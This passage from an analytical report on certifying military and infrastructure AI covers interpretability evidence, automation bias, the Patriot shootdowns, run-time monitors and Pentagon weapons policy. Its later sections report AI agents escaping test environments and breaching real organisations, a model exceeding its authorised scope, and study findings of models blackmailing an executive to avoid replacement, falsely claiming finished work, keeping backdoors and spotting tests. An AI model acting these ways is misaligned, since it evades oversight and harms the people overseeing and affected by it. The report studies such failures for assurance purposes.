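Each pattern the lens finds stands for one item of vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and the list of patterns does not show how the concepts fit together. The researchers could not make sense of some lists. A model can also carry out well-practised behaviour without using these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in a model that was reading a Spanish passage, it named the language as French but went on writing fluent Spanish. The lens might therefore miss harmful behaviour that training had made equally routine. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these patterns is enough to make a model safe.

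Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, repeated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model that anyone can download. In the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he says he expects the lens to suggest hypotheses, raise many false alarms and miss some important things, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. These limits are acceptable for an investigator, who has time to check each hypothesis, but not for the dispatcher, who has half a minute.

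### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

A certifier needs to know whether internal evidence predicts what a model will do in untested conditions. Li and colleagues studied this with 270 very small networks that judged strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on all the training data. One accepted a string if it had as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also required the brackets to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, so an ordinary test could not show which rule a network had learned. A string such as ")(" can distinguish them because it satisfies the first rule but not the second.

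The researchers looked at how each network distributed its attention over familiar strings. Networks with a component that tracked nesting errors usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings, so the internal pattern predicted behaviour that the test score could not.

The researchers then disabled the attention patterns to test whether they caused the behaviour. In networks with one common type of tracking component, this made the networks follow the nesting rule more closely. The component was a good sign that a network followed the rule, yet it interfered with the rule. On familiar strings, disabling attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent on average, so a causal experiment in normal conditions would have suggested that attention hardly mattered.

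This weakens the case for DARPA's preference for causal claims, at least as a general rule. A correlation that predicts failure is useful to a certifier even if nobody knows the mechanism, and a causal finding made under mild conditions may not hold under severe ones.

Other evidence favours causal methods. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be right in unfamiliar conditions. In one of their five tasks, the model had to judge whether an item's price lay between two limits, and the researchers made the task unfamiliar by changing dollars to lira. They first located the internal values that the model used to solve familiar questions. For each new question, they copied the corresponding values into questions that the model had already answered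 correctly. If this produced the same answer that the model had given to the new question, the model was probably using its normal method, and they predicted that its answer was right.

They scored predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. In unfamiliar conditions, their best method improved the average score by nearly 14 per cent over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence. To use it, though, engineers must already know how the model solves the task, which they do for comparing two prices but not for deciding whether a vehicle is military. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting such failures is still a significant challenge for interpretability, and also proposes using internal evidence to choose test cases. That role is more modest and probably more practical for now.

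### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

An explanation helps an operator only if it leads to better decisions. DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran studies with about 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 were guided by a researcher and the rest worked on their own, many of them online. Turek reports that people preferred AI that provided explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable in unusual cases.

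One of the programme's tools explained a diagnosis of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar scans the AI had learned from. In a study, the radiologists could predict the AI's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. That is useful to an operator, who needs to know where a tool will go wrong. But Turek's slides summarise many experiments without giving effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the explanations helped.

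A well-known experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), suggests the opposite. The paper notes that most earlier studies had used AI that was much more accurate than the participants. With such AI, anything that makes people follow its advice raises their scores. The experiment instead used questions on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), participants received the AI's advice without an explanation, with an explanation of its first choice, with explanations of its first two choices, or with one or two explanations depending on the AI's confidence.

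People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations added no measurable benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases. The 2024 reanalysis also found no significant improvement in people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

Explanations can reduce safety even when they leave a person's overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. Without explanations, a person accepts 72 of the right answers and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, making 82 correct decisions. With explanations, the person accepts 76 of the right answers but overrules only 6 of the wrong ones, again making 82. The person now accepts 14 of the AI's errors instead of 10. If the railway relies on its dispatcher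 to catch the classifier's mistakes, the explanations have weakened that protection by increasing automation bias.

The disagreement with DARPA's finding may come from the different kinds of explanation involved. A map that highlights gravel warns the operator, while a fluent argument for the AI's answer persuades them to accept it. DARPA now warns that automated explanations could become fluent but unfaithful stories that lead people to trust a system too much. Persuasion can help, though, where people tend to reject good AI advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found people did this more often than they accepted bad advice.

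People may also need different amounts of detail, and a dispatcher in a hurry might choose none. National Intelligence University (2023) reported two studies in which performance and engagement improved when people could choose how much explanation they received.

### Is interpretability necessary?

Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself. If an explanation matches 90 per cent of the time, the user does not know which cases fall in the other 10 per cent.

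Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. DARPA had promoted its programme with a chart showing performance falling as explainability rises, but Turek's slides label the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than measured results. In her early work for Con Edison, New York's electricity company, Rudin tried to predict which manholes might catch fire or explode. She found that more complicated algorithms helped little and that understanding the data helped more.

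Her argument is strong for much of critical infrastructure, where a model's inputs are temperatures, currents and maintenance dates. An operator there should try a simple model first and ask a supplier to show how much accuracy an opaque one adds. The argument is much weaker for cameras, sonar and text, where nobody has found readable models that perform as well.

The opposing view is that tested performance is enough, and British defence policy leans towards it. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended this view by comparing AI with medicine, as in the earlier aspirin example. But some regulators, including Europe's aviation authority, ask for explainability.

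The comparison with medicine supports AI in many uses, but it also shows the limits of testing. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 100,000, and regulators accept this partly because they can watch for it after approval and withdraw the drug. A drug also stays the same after its trial, while an AI supplier may replace its model within months. Infections and cancers can evolve resistance to a drug through chance mutations and selection, but an enemy can study a classifier and deliberately search for its weak points.

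Interpretability is unnecessary when testing can show that a system meets the required failure rate and operating conditions stay stable. Otherwise, certifiers need other evidence, which could come from the model's internals or from engineered limits around it. In either case, an explanation does not help if it cannot be used to predict the model's behaviour, however clear it is.

### A test for certification evidence

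To count as evidence for certification, an interpretability method should predict a model's failures on cases that the method's developers have not seen. An independent team would choose the cases, including new places, weather and deliberate attacks. Before anyone ran the model on these cases, the developers would record which ones they expected it to get wrong and why. The method would have to predict failures better than the model's own confidence score, which takes almost no effort to obtain.

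Certifiers would also need to know how often the method misses a bad model. The independent team could plant hidden faults in some models, such as a backdoor or a reliance on gravel, and mix them with sound ones. If the method caught all of 14 faulty models, the team could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it catches more than four in five faults of that kind. If it also passed all of 29 sound models, they could conclude with the same confidence that it wrongly rejects fewer than one in ten. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so certifiers should include real failures from service whenever they have them.

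An interpretability method with known error rates could replace some testing. Suppose reviewers think a system is equally likely to be sound or to fail once in 1,000 uses. They need 2,943 uses without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that it is sound, by the Bayesian calculation used earlier for software. If the system first passes a check that catches four in five unsound systems and wrongly rejects one sound system in ten, they need 1,440. For a railway that meets one obstacle a day, the check saves about four years of testing. For an aircraft system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion hours, the same check would still leave about 1.4 billion hours of testing.

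## Can people and safeguards keep an AI system under control in operation?

When neither testing nor inspection can show that an AI system will fail rarely enough, its operators can still try to catch each failure before it does harm. They can have a person check the system's proposals or install equipment that overrides it.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's bad advice. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) separates errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Human review can do little about omissions, because if the track classifier misses a fallen tree, the dispatcher has nothing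 to approve or refuse.

Some of the largest measured effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was AI advice. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Experience does not always help, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

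In two experiments simulating decisions about whether to kill, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies, and a robot then gave them its opinion, which was random. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that this advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had identified someone as a civilian than as an enemy, so people may resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire.

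Soldiers have done better in recent studies. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its quality better than the public's did. The researchers suspect that military education helps, but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and taking a 12-minute survey is very different from working a night shift in a war.

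*Black Box Warfare* (2026) gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a close replica of a real targeting system and found more aversion to the algorithm than automation bias. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. That is encouraging, but accepting more advice improves decisions only if the advice is good.

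Aversion to automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Of these experiments, the closest to control-room work had operators look for undersea threats with or without a tool that marks possible targets. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that the tool did not improve detection or classification when operators were alert. With the tool, their detection did not get worse as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A test on alert operators only, such as those on a day shift, would miss both the benefit and the overconfidence.

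These results don't give a single figure for how many errors a person will catch. Part of the difference probably comes from what people had learned to expect, since the radiologists had just seen ten correct answers in a row. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and its reviewer catches 6, so 4 get through. An improved version makes 2 errors, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches just a quarter of them, so 1.5 get through on average. Fewer errors get through than before, but the reduction is proportionally smaller than the reduction in the system's own errors. An engineer who assumed that the reviewer still caught 60 per cent would predict 0.8 errors, about half the true figure. Anyone who counts a reviewer as a safeguard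 should therefore measure the catch rate again whenever the system changes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by computer. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 1992 he warned against relying on automatic mode, but the Army had just used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and was pleased with the results.

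Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

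The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many causes found by the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were meant to cover every such missile in the world, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

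US Central Command's investigation attributed the shootdown more to the aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found the Patriot crew had followed the rules and the jet's failed identification equipment had led Patriot to misidentify it. The British board agreed that a reply from that equipment would have prevented the shootdown. But the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005) found that the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises, so planners had good reason to expect that friendly aircraft might not reply.

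After losing the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby so that people could check again before anything fired. In early April, a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire by itself. One fired, and its interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

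According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile there, locked on to the jet. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) says instead that Patriot misclassified the jet itself. In either case, the commanders had added a human safeguard without making sure that the operators knew how the machine would respond.

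The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get that permission. Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that similar restrictions still applied in 2017. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) calls the loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns. That seems overstated, since Iraq fired no further ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but commanders could not have known this when they imposed the restriction.

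#### What the shootdowns say about reliability

The Defense Science Board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, so it had worked by the usual measure of its mission. But two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

The same two errors amount to one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 of the coalition's 41,000 flights, so 99.995 per cent of flights escaped Patriot's fire. But a weapon can need much higher reliability than that when targets are rare and friendly aircraft are common, and Patriot had only nine real missiles to shoot at. To keep friendly aircraft below one in 100 engagements, it could have shot down no more than about one in 450,000 flights.

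Patriot is also weak evidence that the opacity of AI is to blame, because its computer applied criteria that engineers had programmed, and operational tests had already shown that it misclassified aircraft and missiles. Crew training did not cover this problem. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

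The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, though it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require automation. Hawley doubts that more control will help much by itself. He argues that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. Since 2003 the Army has taught crews to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports similar mistakes in later tests when events did not follow the script.

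### How long a reviewer has

Targeting staff may have longer for each decision than the minute a Patriot crew had, but they may also have thousands of decisions to make. Steckler quotes an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's Maven programme, as saying that the number of targets it could process rose from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 once Anthropic's Claude was added to Maven.

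One person reviewing 5,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 17 seconds for each. More reviewers would allow more time per target, as the table shows.

| Reviewers on duty at all times | People needed, in eight-hour shifts | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 min 26 s | 17 s |
| 10 | 30 | 14 min | 2 min 53 s |
| 50 | 150 | 1 h 12 min | 14 min |
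| 100 | 300 | 2 h 24 min | 29 min |

These times are upper limits, because they leave out meals, handovers and days off. If two people have to check each target separately, the times halve. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided into three shifts had to review 5,000 targets a day, they would have less than two minutes for each. The staff cuts that make such a system attractive can therefore take away the time needed for review.

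However, the 5,000 figure is what Maven can process, and forces strike far fewer targets. War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, puts the 2026 campaign against Iran at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 342 a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have nearly half an hour per strike. The public figures do not include how many people reviewed each target or for how long. Similar claims about Gaza are disputed. Press reports said that Israeli officers approved some suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong.

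Even if reviewers stay equally careful, a faster tempo produces more mistakes. Suppose one proposed target in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. At 100 targets a day, one wrong target gets through every two days. At 5,000 a day, 25 get through every day. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also points out that AI can increase the speed and scale of attacks on lawful targets. Checking targets one by one would not address this, because each target could pass.

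More time to review a target also does little good if the reviewer sees only the information that misled the system. At the start of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed many children. Press accounts of the preliminary US inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target data. Investigators have not publicly established that AI chose the school or contributed to the error, so the strike is not evidence of an AI failure. Outdated data can also mislead human planners, and a reviewer can correct the error only by checking a newer source.

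### Decision support that counts as human control

Maven is a decision-support system, so a person formally makes each decision to strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such systems. They describe how one might work. Analysts ask for targets, and the system combines intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one, and the system proposes aircraft and munitions. If the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, and the system proposes a bomb with a larger blast and gives a new estimate of civilian harm.

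A commander can refuse a recommended target at any point, but the system has already determined most of what the commander considers. If it examines 40,000 buildings and lists 50, people review only those 50. If the list omits a military headquarters, nobody is likely to notice. The ranking affects which targets get attention first, and the confidence level affects how much attention each one gets.

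A system's estimate of civilian harm can be wrong for the same reason as its choice of target. Suppose the system uses an old map that labels a clinic as a warehouse. It may propose the building as a target and predict few civilian casualties. The commander seems to have two reasons to approve the strike, but both depend on the same map. A separate team with separate data would provide an independent check, though it would use up some of the time the system was meant to save.

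Human staffs have always filtered information for commanders, who seldom saw the raw intelligence, and they too overlooked buildings and trusted old maps. But a commander can ask a staff officer how an entry got on the list, and several officers are unlikely to miss exactly the same things. With AI, the filtering may happen inside a model whose stated reasons are unreliable, and every headquarters may use the same model. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgment deeper into the system. A signature at the end is therefore weak evidence of control. Better evidence would be how often reviewers reject proposals and how many planted errors they find.

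### Run-time assurance

Engineers can sometimes replace the human reviewer with an automated monitor simple enough to verify. In *run-time assurance*, this monitor checks an unverified component as it runs and hands control to a verified backup before the system crosses a safety limit. The unverified component can therefore be a learned model that nobody fully understands.

Suppose an AI drives a supply vehicle across a test range and must not cross a certain line. The monitor repeatedly reads the vehicle's position and speed and calculates whether the backup, a simple braking controller, could still stop the vehicle in time. The AI keeps driving until the last point at which the backup could do so. The switching rule then disconnects the AI, and the backup applies the brakes.

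If the vehicle travels at speed v, the switch takes a time t, and the brakes slow the vehicle at a rate a, the distance needed is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

If the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, starts braking after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 5 metres per second squared, it covers 10 metres before the brakes act and another 40 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore hand over control at least 50 metres before the line.

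Each number in the formula is an assumption that engineers have to justify. On ice, braking deceleration might fall to 2 metres per second squared, which would raise the stopping distance to 110 metres. A monitor set for dry ground would then let the vehicle slide 60 metres past the line. The AI might also be accelerating the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared when the monitor acts, which would add more than 4 metres. Engineers add margins for such cases, but larger margins make the monitor interrupt the AI more often, and frequent stops make the vehicle less useful.

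Adding a monitor and backup reduces both the amount of testing and the need to repeat it, two of the problems that make learned models so hard to certify. Suppose the AI heads dangerously for the line once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail on one such occasion in 10,000. The vehicle then crosses the line once in a million hours. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone would take about 3 million hours without a crossing. Testers could instead confirm the AI's rate in at least a few hundred hours and put the monitor and backup through about 30,000 trials, many of them on a test bench. They can also update the AI without repeating the bench trials, provided the new version does not approach the line more often or in ways that the monitor was not built to handle.

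#### The X-62A

The US Air Force and DARPA have let AI fly the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt so that experimental software can control it. The aircraft's safety systems can disconnect that software when the aircraft exceeds set limits, and safety pilots on board can also take over. DARPA announced in April 2024 that AI had flown the aircraft on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against a crewed F-16. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of software during that period. The safety pilots never had to activate the safety switch during a dogfight.

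Those safeguards let the teams revise the software between flights without first proving that every version was safe. Twenty-one flights are far too few to establish that the AI is reliable, and although the pilots did not intervene, that does not show how often the automatic limits acted. The X-62A also had trained pilots as a backup, which a small drone lacks. The tests are good evidence that engineers can contain an unproven AI pilot well enough to experiment with it, but not that such a pilot is ready for combat.

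### Protection systems in plants and grids

Industry has long used a similar arrangement with conventional controllers, as in the separate safety systems of a chemical plant. On the power grid, protective relays disconnect a line within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault. Railway interlocking prevents signallers from setting two trains on conflicting routes.

These protection systems are often simpler than run-time assurance for a vehicle because they compare a measurement with a fixed threshold and do not have to predict what a complicated controller will do next. Many also have their own sensors, so they can still work when a faulty sensor misleads the AI controller. The monitor in the vehicle example would share the AI's navigation errors if it took its position from the AI's navigation system. An operator who adds AI to a plant can keep the existing safety system, as long as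 the AI cannot change that system's settings.

That separation also has to hold against attackers. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers, and the plant shut down. An AI agent with wide access to a plant's network could give intruders another way to reach those controllers, or could reach them itself by mistake.

In a power grid, a state that is safe for one machine can be dangerous for the whole system. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line, but its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload. In August 2003, relays that responded to heavy load as if it were a fault helped to spread a blackout to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. If one faulty AI model ran in hundreds of substations, it could cause a blackout even if each protection system worked exactly as designed.

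### Where no safe state exists

Run-time assurance depends on a limit that instruments can measure and an action that is safe to fall back on. Some limits on targeting are measurable, so a simple monitor can keep a weapon inside a geographical area, disarm it after an hour or block coordinates on a list of protected sites. But it cannot determine whether a man beside a lorry is a soldier or a farmer. A monitor that could tell them apart would need the same abilities as the AI it was checking, and would be just as hard to verify.

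Holding fire is usually the safe choice when a planned strike can wait, but it may not be in air defence. A Patriot crew that fires may kill a friendly pilot, and one that holds fire may let a missile hit a barracks. A backup that never fires protects the pilot but leaves the soldiers exposed, so commanders have to decide which error is worse, and the right decision can change within the hour.

Software agents pose a similar difficulty. The same command can be routine maintenance on one computer and sabotage on another. Stopping an agent partway through a task may leave a database unusable, and it cannot undo the leak of a document. Developers can limit an agent's access, for example by giving it no route to the internet or requiring a person to approve payments. These limits don't depend on predicting what the agent will do, but they have to work even when a capable agent tries to get around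 them.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reported in summer 2026 that AI agents had broken out of their test environments while attempting cybersecurity tasks, according to a summary of CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*.

The attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, an off switch was of little use because nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents needed to be stopped.

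At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training.

The problem recurred on 20 September when, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

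The failure rate behind these incidents is unknown because the companies have not said how many runs passed without trouble. Several incidents happened in tests that asked agents to attack computers, so an agent that files maintenance reports may behave quite differently. An armed force that wants agents for cyber operations, however, would be using them for much the same work as in those tests. The developers also failed to contain these systems even though they knew them better than any customer could and had specialists to contain them.

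OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. A lack of control delayed a capable product, and more evidence would not have made it ready for release, because the tests had already shown that the model itself was at fault.

### CNAS on alignment

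An agent that exceeds its authority may be doing what its training rewarded. *Alignment* means that a system pursues the objectives its developers or operators intended. CNAS's working paper *Off Target* (March 2026) examines what misalignment would mean for national security. Its main claim is that capability has limited the use of AI until now, but that a lack of trust will increasingly be the main limit.

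CNAS separates misalignment from ordinary unreliability. Greater capability makes an unreliable system better at its job, but it may only make a system that has learned the wrong objective better at pursuing that objective. In one experiment, researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. In another, an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went right instead of going to the coin. A test with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem.

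For large language models, CNAS relies on several findings from 2025 and earlier. Models in a simulated company often blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In conversations typical of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. Models with a backdoor kept it through standard safety training. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. That makes good behaviour in an evaluation harder to interpret.

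CNAS concedes that the blackmail scenarios were contrived and that models had behaved worse in experiments than in real use. It also notes that some newer models were both more capable and better behaved, so misalignment need not increase with capability. The incidents in the following months strengthen its case because agents reached real organisations, though mostly during tests.

The paper's strongest argument is that military use could make alignment harder. Developers train commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military model may have to withhold secrets from its own users, deceive an enemy and help to plan attacks, though only with proper authority. War also produces unfamiliar situations, in which a wrongly learned objective is more likely to show in a model's behaviour. CNAS recommends, among other measures, that agencies buy from at least two independent developers,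 so that one model's faults do not affect every system and agencies can use one model to help to check another.

The claim about trust is a forecast, and it partly contradicts the argument that missing assurance already holds adoption back. CNAS says earlier models were mostly not good enough for the work. Its executive vice president, Paul Scharre, wrote in *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* the same month that the real obstacles were bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. The two views are compatible if trust becomes decisive only when armed forces want to give AI wider access and authority. An intelligence assistant that can read a few files may be useful without much trust, but the same assistant could do far more good or harm if connected to command systems.

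## What evidence do armed forces require before they field AI?

An official in the armed forces has to approve a drone before it can choose its own targets, or an intelligence assistant before it can connect to command systems. In the United States, the evidence that official needs depends mainly on whether the system counts as a weapon. The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

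The Directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Suppose an armed aircraft carries the vehicle classifier from the earlier examples. If an operator marks three tanks and the aircraft attacks only those three, it is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

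### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Nobody has to approve each strike, because a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target. Officials often misunderstand this. In 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that policy required a person in every decision to fire, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". In June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon itself claimed that the Directive keeps a human operator in the loop, although the 2023 text does not require this.

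Each weapon must go through verification, which checks that engineers built it to its specification, and validation, which checks that it serves its purpose. It must also go through developmental testing, which looks for faults during design, and operational testing, in which troops use it in realistic conditions. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get the operator's input.

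Testers of weapons with AI must confirm that the model is as robust as its design requirements specify and that programmers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After any change, the testers must check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests.

The Directive requires "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements but does not specify a maximum failure rate. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds. Each weapon needs its own figure, because a gun that shoots down drones over open sea can do less harm than a bomber over a city. Without that figure, testers cannot calculate whether they need 300 trials or 30,000, and the test budget may end up determining what counts as "sufficient confidence".

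#### Senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to one of a few exempt categories. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

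At the first review, the officials check the design, a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. At the second, they check for:

- tests of reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions, including enemy action;
- a demonstration that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly;
- controls that trained operators understand and can use to switch functions off;
- training and doctrine that explain the weapon's limits;
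- protection against tampering and cyberattack, and a system for monitoring changes in use;
- a full legal review.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. A learned model may change every few months, so it matters a great deal who decides whether a change requires a new review.

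Senior review is not required for semi-autonomous weapons, or for supervised systems that target equipment rather than people and defend crewed bases and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriot's automatic mode contributed to one of the shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in urgent cases.

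The public cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A list of the weapons that reviewers rejected, with reasons, would be some of the best evidence on whether weak assurance keeps weapons out of service. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a policy but called the Directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

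#### What falls outside the Directive

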